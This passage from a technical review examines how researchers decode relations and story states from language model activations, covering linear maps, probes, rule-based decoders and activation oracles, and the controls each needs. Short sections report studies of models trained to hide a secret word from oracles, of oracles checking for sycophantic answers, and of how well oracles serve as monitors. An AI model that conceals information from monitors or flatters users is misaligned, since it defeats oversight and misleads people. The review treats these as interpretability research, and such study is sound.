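| Athlete to sport | 0.95 | 17 | 63.6 |
| Landmark to continent | 0.92 | 270 | 189.4 |
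| Person to university | 0.59 | 24,000 | 1.3 |
| Person to father | 0.07 | 5,100 | 1.0 |
| Company to CEO | 0.05 | 32,000 | 1.0 |

Across 28 relations, the rank correlation between the lens score and faithfulness was 0.74. It rose to 0.78 after the researchers controlled for how many subjects share each answer and how common the answer's first token is. This suggests the maps work best where the answer is already among the model's strongest associations with the subject. A map may therefore score high on faithfulness while containing little information about the relation.

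The exceptions are mostly relations with very few or very many possible answers. There are only a few continents, so a map can often find the right one even if a landmark is not known for its continent. The high score for universities is less meaningful because only the first token of the answer counts. The model's answer was "University" for 54 of the 91 people, which a map can match without identifying any particular university.

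The lens predicted less well in the six other models tested, with correlations of 0.43 to 0.69. In Qwen3 8B, the correlation ranged from 0.24 to 0.73 across eight versions of the neutral prompt. In GPT-J and Qwen3 8B, passing the subject's activation through the model's output layer predicted better than the lens. This simpler method also uses no information about the relation, so its success still supports the same general conclusion.

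### Asking the question in other words

A map that encodes "capital of" should not depend on how the question is worded. Hernandez and colleagues recalculated some of their maps with different prompts. Faithfulness was 0.84 to 0.87 across four wordings of the question about capitals, and 0.41 to 0.46 across three wordings of the question about occupations.

In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) studied rewording in more detail, using questions about sentences instead of facts about entities. For example, they asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B which language a sentence was in or whether it was true. They then trained a linear probe to predict the model's answer probabilities from its activation for the sentence without the question.

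For the question about truth, the researchers used three pairs of answers: "True" and "False", "Valid" and "Invalid", and "Yes" and "No". The probes did about equally well on all three with Llama, but their scores varied considerably with Gemma, especially in early layers. They also translated the question about language. With Gemma, the Spanish and Italian versions lowered the probe's score by an average of 12.5 points. With Llama, only the Italian version had much effect, lowering the score by 6.7 points.

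Each wording had its own probe, so these results do not show whether a probe trained on one wording works on another. The probe's input is the sentence alone, so only the answers it has to predict can change with the wording. Gemma's scores therefore vary because its answers to some versions of the question were harder to predict from the same activations, not because it represented the sentences differently.

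This also limits what rewording can show about facts. If a model answers "Canberra" to two versions of the question about Australia's capital, a map that finds "Canberra" will match both, whether it encodes "capital of" or just a strong association between Australia and Canberra. It is more useful to keep most of the question but change the answer, such as by asking for the largest city instead of the capital.

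The study also found that Hernandez and colleagues' method can miss linear information. On most of the questions, a probe trained on the model's answers did much better than a map built from slopes. Low faithfulness is therefore weak evidence that a relation has no linear representation.

### Names as clues

Faithfulness measures agreement with the model's answer, which may be a guess. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025) built the PRISM datasets to separate facts that a model has memorised from answers it reaches in other ways.

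They asked for each fact in at least five wordings. If an answer was among the model's top three predictions for at least five of them, they counted it as confident. If it appeared for only one, they treated it as a guess. They then looked for three shortcuts:

- To see whether the name suggested the answer, they had the model complete sentences such as "[X] is a common name in the following country:".
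- To see whether the wording suggested it, they replaced the name with "He", "She" or another generic subject.
- They also checked whether the answer overlapped with the subject's name.

An example counted as exact recall only if the answer was correct and confident, none of these checks flagged it, and the subject's Wikipedia page was popular enough that the model had probably learned the fact.

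The examples of shortcuts use invented names, so the models had no facts about them to recall. Llama 2 7B still confidently predicted that Ha Songmin was a citizen of South Korea, and GPT-2 XL predicted that Hirashima Hideyoshi was a citizen of Japan.

Such shortcuts may be common in existing datasets. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 facts from CounterFact, a widely used dataset, that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Their checks flagged 510 of them, 335 for the wording, 155 for the name and 20 for both. A flag shows only that a shortcut was available. The model may well have learned that Giuseppe Angeli was Italian, even though his name also suggests it.

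Hernandez and colleagues took many of their relations from CounterFact. They kept only facts that the model got right, but these can still include lucky guesses. Two of their other relations cover only what a name suggests about a person's birthplace or religion. In Rohweder and colleagues' tests, the maps for both had a faithfulness of 0.97, among the highest scores. An affine map can therefore recover a name's associations very well, which may partly explain the score of 0.92 for people's native languages.

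A model can also associate a name with the wrong person. The entity lens linked the actor Barry Sobel to "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", apparently because the model confused him with the rabbi Henry Sobel. If the model's answer to a question about the actor relies on the same confusion, a map can still be fully faithful to that answer.

It would be useful to calculate faithfulness separately for PRISM's categories, because there is some reason to expect it to differ between them. When Saynova and colleagues stopped the last token of the prompt from attending to the subject in GPT-2 XL, the probability of the answer fell by up to 80% for exact recall but hardly changed for the shortcuts. A small change is expected when the wording suggests the answer. It is surprising when the answer depends on the name, and the researchers say this needs further analysis.

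### Same subject, different answers

Kazuo Ishiguro has a Japanese name and was born in Japan, but he is a British citizen. A decoder that relied on his name would get his birthplace right and his citizenship wrong. To show that it uses the relation, a decoder should give different correct answers for the same held-out subject under different relations.

Rohweder and colleagues ran a test of this kind with 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. OLMo 3 7B correctly named both cities for all of them. The researchers used the other countries to build a map for each relation, and split each map into a constant, the same for every country, and a subject term, which depends on the country. They then combined one relation's constant with the other relation's subject term. They did the same for athletes, with the relations "plays the sport" and "plays the position".

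The table shows how many correct answers each combination gave.

| Added to the relation's constant | Capital (of 22) | Largest city (of 22) | Position (of 24) | Sport (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own subject term | 12 | 12 | 19 | 22 |
| The other relation's subject term | 12 | 8 | 21 | 21 |
| The entity lens | 7 | 4 | 18 | 21 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 7 | 6 |

The complete maps produced 12 capitals and 12 largest cities, so they distinguish the two relations to some extent. But the capital map did just as well when its subject term was replaced with the one from the largest-city map, so the constant seems to contain most of the information about which relation to decode.

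That is a problem, because a constant can carry only part of a relation. The model's output layer scores each token with a weighted sum, so the two parts of the map simply add up, apart from a rescaling that does not affect the order:

score for "Canberra" = fixed bonus for "Canberra" + its association with Australia

The bonus is the same whichever country the question is about. A map could find capitals by favouring cities that are typically capitals and choosing the one most associated with the country. This works for Canberra because being a capital is a property of the city itself. The word-pair classifiers did much the same when they learned that "animal" is a typical category name.

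Maps for "born in" and "citizen of" that share a subject term and differ only in their constants would fail if the same answers had to switch places. In a constructed example, one person was born in France and is a citizen of Japan, and another was born in Japan and is a citizen of France. When the question switches from birthplace to citizenship, the change in constants would have to favour Japan for the first person and France for the second. But the change is the same for both people, so at least one of the four answers will be wrong.

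*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) shows how maps with different matrices could pass this test. In the paper's small one-layer model, each subject's vector is the sum of separate vectors for its answers under different relations, and a small network selects the answer that the question asks for. All relations share the same set of possible answers, so the network can't select an answer by its type. After training, the researchers froze this network and gave the model a new set of random facts, with new subject vectors to match. The network still selected the right answers, so it had learned to pick out relations rather than memorised particular facts. This shows that a transformer can represent relations in this way, but large language models trained on ordinary text may not.

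Family relations would be a demanding test for those models. The dataset has 748 people with both a father and a mother listed, and both answers are people's names. But the maps' faithfulness was only 7% for each relation, which is too low for swapping their parts to be informative.

Arithmetic comes closest to meeting the standard. Christ and colleagues used 50 relations such as "plus 6" and "minus 3", which turn 13 into 19 and 10. The same numbers are answers to many relations, so a fixed bonus for each number would not be enough to pick the right one. They trained a small network to produce a map for each relation from a vector for the relation's name. On relations the network had not been trained on, its maps gave the right answer 96% of the time on average.

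They also replaced the relation vectors with random ones. The network still memorised its training examples perfectly but did far worse on held-out pairs of numbers and answers. A distinct label for each relation is therefore enough for a perfect training score, but success on new pairs depended on what the real vectors encode about the relations. On the larger set of ordinary relations, the network produced good maps for new relations only when those relations were close to ones it had trained on.

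The arithmetic result does not show how much of the calculation the language model had done. The network trained on thousands of sums, and the vectors for numbers and for names like "plus 6" may be orderly enough for it to have learned to add on its own.

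## Decoders that bring rules or knowledge of their own

A decoder for arithmetic may learn to add during its own training. Other decoders start with a rule that the researcher wrote, or are complete language models with their own knowledge of the world. These decoders can give much fuller answers than a linear probe, but it is harder to tell how much of an answer came from the activations.

### Following a football from room to room

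*Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) presents decoders that track where people and objects are as a story unfolds. The stories come from bAbI, a collection of simple computer-generated texts, and each has four people, three objects and six rooms. A language model, usually Qwen2.5 7B, reads the story, and the decoder receives the model's activation at the end of each sentence.

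Suppose Mary is in the kitchen and picks up a football. When she goes to the garden, the football goes with her, although the sentence about her move doesn't mention it. If she then puts it down and leaves, it stays in the garden. Liu's main decoder predicts only where each person is and who holds each object. A fixed rule then works out where the object is:

- If somebody holds the object, it is wherever that person is.
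- If nobody holds it, it is wherever it was after the previous sentence.

Liu compared this method with decoders that predict object locations directly. The table shows each method's accuracy across every object after every sentence in 1,200 test stories. The last column gives the share of stories with no mistakes.

| Method | Decoder | Locations correct | Whole stories correct |
|---|---|---|---|
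| Direct | Linear probe | 42.0% | 0.0% |
| Direct | Small network, event-dependent transitions | 51.5% | 1.7% |
| Direct | Transformer, event-dependent transitions | 77.5% | 24.2% |
| With the rule | Small network, each sentence separately | 46.2% | 0.1% |
| With the rule | Small network, fixed transitions | 67.4% | 3.5% |
| With the rule | Small network, event-dependent transitions | 98.1% | 82.8% |
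| With the rule | Sequence model | 99.6% | 92.3% |

The rule helped little when the network read each sentence separately. After a sentence about John, such a network has to find Mary's location in that sentence's activation. It was right about people's locations only 51% of the time.

Transitions let the decoder carry information from one sentence to the next. The decoder scores each possible state and each possible change of state, and picks the sequence with the highest total. With fixed transitions, it can learn that people usually stay where they are, but not when they move. With event-dependent transitions, the activation also affects the scores for changes, so "Mary went to the garden" can make a move to the garden likely for Mary and unlikely for everyone else. With these transitions, accuracy on people's locations rose to 98.7%. The sequence model instead combines activations from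 the whole story, including later sentences, before it predicts anything.

### What the activations contribute

When Liu gave the rule the true holder of each object and the true location of each person, it produced every object location correctly. The connection between Mary's move and the football's is therefore built into the decoder, so a correct answer does not show that the language model made that connection.

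The transition model supplies the memory. With the same activations and the same rule, it raised accuracy from 46.2% to 98.1%. It only needs information about what has just happened from each activation, and the words of the current sentence already contain that. When Liu tested this by replacing the activations with the sentence's vocabulary embeddings, accuracy rose slightly, to 98.5%. The 98.1% is therefore not evidence that Qwen keeps track of people and objects. The size of the language model also made almost no difference, and a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters reached 98.0%.

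The effect of the extra labels is harder to isolate. The rule-based decoders train on people's locations and objects' holders, while the direct ones train only on objects' locations. With the same kind of network and transitions, the two methods are 47 points apart, but this gap combines the effects of the labels and the rule. Training a decoder on all three kinds of label without the rule could separate the two effects.

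The language model could still track the story in some form, but other studies suggest that language models track less of it than Liu's decoder does. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave CodeLlama 13B texts in which objects move between seven boxes, ending with an incomplete sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". At the last word, linear probes detected whether an object was in Box 1 with nearly 90% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Probes for which box each object was in identified the correct box less than 30% of the time, where chance is about 12%. The model seems to collect the relevant information once it is clear which box matters, rather than keep track of all seven throughout the text.

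On a similar task, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found that a probe was much better at reading what the text first stated (0.54 to 0.87) than the state after later changes (0.00 to 0.29). Liu's results for separate sentences may therefore be a better guide than the 98.1% to what the activations contain.

Liu did not test the decoder on unseen names or wordings, but it did transfer to longer stories. A version with a sequence model, trained on one bAbI task, reached 97.3% on another whose stories were more than three times as long. This rules out memorised stories, but new bAbI stories reuse the same few names and verbs. New wordings would be easy to add to the test, but new names would be harder because the decoder has separate output weights for each person and object, and so none for a person absent from its training.

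### Activation oracles and text inversion

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by training copies of the models they wanted to study. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens and a question in ordinary English, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add an activation v from the model under study to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

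new h = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The scaling makes the added vector as long as the one already there. The oracle's remaining layers then process the result and generate an answer.

In about 600,000 of the million training examples, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the tokens that the activations came from. This is practice for text inversion, which means recovering the input text from the activations. An oracle that recovers "Amelia is the mother of James" can answer a question about James's mother from that sentence, whether or not the model under study had computed the relation.

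A decoder can pass some of the tests researchers have used by text inversion alone. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested LatentQA, the method that activation oracles extend, on six kinds of fact, such as countries' currencies and athletes' sports. A LatentQA decoder for Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64%, and so did Llama when given only the input text and the question.

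The researchers then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and had an ordinary copy of Llama answer questions from the reconstruction. This method did better than LatentQA on four kinds of fact, sometimes only slightly, and eight points worse on the other two. The activations therefore preserve enough of the text to support most of LatentQA's score.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) turns the same idea into a method. Its system reconstructs the text before receiving any question, and a second language model answers from the reconstruction alone. On questions about the source text, the system scored 0.608 with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.423 for an activation oracle. Part of this lead comes from further training that rewarded reconstructions for supporting correct answers, but the system scored 0.458 without it. If text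 recovery alone can score this well, a good score on such questions can't show that an oracle does anything more.

### PersonaQA: facts that are not in the text

Li and colleagues created PersonaQA so that text inversion could not give the answer. They invented 72 people with six attributes each, such as a country and a favourite food, and trained a language model on their biographies and interviews, which stored the facts in the model's weights. They then gave the model only "My name is" and a name, and asked the decoder about the person's attributes.

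There are three versions. In the original, the attributes suit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the shuffled version, he comes from France and likes skiing. The fantasy version uses invented words throughout, such as Gravos Brixuna from Veloria. The table shows the LatentQA decoder's accuracy. In the last row, the model under study had learned the shuffled attributes, but the researchers scored the answers against the original ones.

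| Model had learned | Correct answer is | Country | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Fantasy | Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shuffled | Original | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

In the last row, the model had learned that Mohammad Aziz is French, but the decoder's answers for country matched the original version 94% of the time and the facts the model had learned only 3% of the time. The decoder must have recovered the name and inferred the country from it. This is a lexical shortcut, like guessing a family relation from a name's gender, except that the decoder had the association before it saw any activations.

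Li and colleagues also tried the reverse, training the decoder on invented facts that the model under study had never seen and then asking it about that model's activations. The decoder still gave the invented answers 12 to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of these answers may have matched by chance, but even those must have come from the decoder.

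Activation oracles did somewhat better than LatentQA on a similar test, a shuffled version that Karvonen and colleagues built with 100 people. The oracles for open models scored about 14%, compared with about 5% for copies without oracle training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 35%. The facts were not in the text, and shuffling had broken the usual link between names and attributes, so the oracles probably got some of the facts from the activations.

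The oracles could also have gained something by guessing common answers, because shuffling doesn't change how many people like each sport. Li and colleagues found signs of this with Patchscopes, a method that needs no training and makes one attempt per layer. It scored 27% for board games on their shuffled version, but Llama scored 19% with as many attempts and no activations. One could measure the oracles' guessing by giving them activations for the same names, taken from the model before it learned the facts.

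The low scores are ambiguous too. Karvonen and colleagues' models answered over 80% of open questions about the invented people correctly, but only about 55% of yes/no questions, so what they had learned was fragile. A model may also retrieve someone's favourite food only when a question asks for it. In that case, the activations for "My name is" followed by a name would not contain the answer, and no oracle could read it from them.

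An oracle can also miss information that is present. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained versions of Qwen3 8B to use a secret word without revealing it. For models that gave helpful hints, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on models with the same secret word named it only 35% of the time, although linear probes could still find the word inside the oracles.

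### Vague and invented answers

An activation oracle answers in free text, whereas a probe usually outputs a label from a fixed list. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, asked oracles about Qwen3 models that were reasoning through problems. They classified 49.4% of the responses as vague. One example was that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which is true of almost any hard sum. Other responses were specific but wrong. For example, the oracle referred to eggs laid by hens when Qwen was working out how many ice cubes were left in a frying pan.

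In one of their tests, Qwen received a puzzle that was either complete or missing a key fact, such as a prompt that gave a swimming pool's length and width or only its area. The researchers inserted the same neutral phrases into Qwen's reasoning on both versions and gave the oracle the activations for those phrases. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same verdict for both versions on whether information was missing, and it never identified the missing fact. The activations for a few neutral words may not have contained that fact, but the oracle also reported missing information in 59% of the complete puzzles.

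In nine trials about topics that Chinese models censor, an oracle detected censorship seven times without any activations and five times with Qwen's activations. Nine trials are too few to show that activations made it worse. But an oracle trained from Qwen shares much of Qwen's knowledge, so it may answer correctly about the Tiananmen protests without using the activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a conference version of the study, recommends that researchers always include a test without activations and tasks that text inversion cannot solve.

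Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reduced some of these problems. Much of the improvement came from training the oracles on new questions about what a model would write next, chosen to be hard to answer from the text so far. Together with other changes, these questions raised the score for avoiding invented details from 68.8% to 84.6%. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, where 0 is chance, so vague answers remained common. The new oracles also did better on a test with identical tokens in different contexts.

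An oracle's measured performance also depends on how its answers are scored. On a test of whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear, the original oracle answered "No" so often that its accuracy was 50%, but the relative scores it gave to "Yes" and "No" had an AUC of 0.83. Bauer and colleagues think this explains much of the poor performance that Jakkli and colleagues found on such a task. It may not explain all of it, because Jakkli and colleagues also reported AUCs, which were about 0.55 to 0.60.

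Asking the same question several times can filter out some made-up answers. In the secret-word game, 46.6% of the oracle's single answers were right. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases qualified. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) likewise found that agreement among twenty answers was the best guide to confidence when the oracle wrote freely. But agreement doesn't show where an answer came from, because a decoder that infers Pakistan from the name Mohammad Aziz may do so every time.

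### Choosing a control

The most useful control for Liu's decoder is to run it on the text alone. Liu reports this control only for the decoder with event-dependent transitions, where the activations gave no advantage. It would be more informative for the decoder that reads each sentence separately, because the current sentence's embeddings can't reveal where Mary went three sentences earlier. If the activations did much better than the text in that case, the language model must have carried the information forward.

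An untrained-model baseline would add less, because Liu's decoder could probably identify the events even from the activations of a model with random weights, and do the rest of the task itself. An oracle's low score would be hard to interpret, because a random model's activations would look nothing like those the oracle was trained on, and researchers would have to train a new oracle on them. Selectivity has a similar problem, because a decoder as large as an oracle could probably memorise many random labels.

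For an oracle, the equivalent of Liu's control is a copy of the same language model, trained on the same questions but given the text instead of activations. Bauer and colleagues tried this once and found that the two performed similarly, though they do not consider the result reliable.

When the text contains the answer, no oracle can do better than a perfect reader of the text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves a version of this and measures how far oracles fall short. A language model judge had to tell the true description of a conversation from several similar false ones. On a scale where 0% is no better than with evidence from the wrong conversation and 100% is perfect, the judge scored 92 to 100% with the transcript and 19% with an oracle's answer. The oracle was at a disadvantage because it was asked only a general question and did not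 see the descriptions.

Oracles could be more useful when the text does not settle the question. Denamganaï also asked whether a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer, and checked by rerunning the model without the hint. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the oracle's answers revealed little of it. Bauer and colleagues similarly found that oracles trained on narrow tasks could match linear probes but never clearly beat them. So when researchers can specify a relation in advance, they may lose little accuracy by using a simple probe such as the Polar Probe's linear map, which brings no knowledge of its own.

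Li and colleagues suggest testing decoders on questions that the decoder and the model under study would answer differently. For family relations, one could train two copies of a model on opposite facts, so that Amelia is James's mother in one and his daughter in the other. The same decoder would then be given each copy's activations for the two names. If its answer changed to match, the text, the names and the decoder's own knowledge could not explain the change. The decoder might still have learned only to associate Amelia with the word "mother", so the test should also include families in which Amelia is one person's mother and another's daughter.
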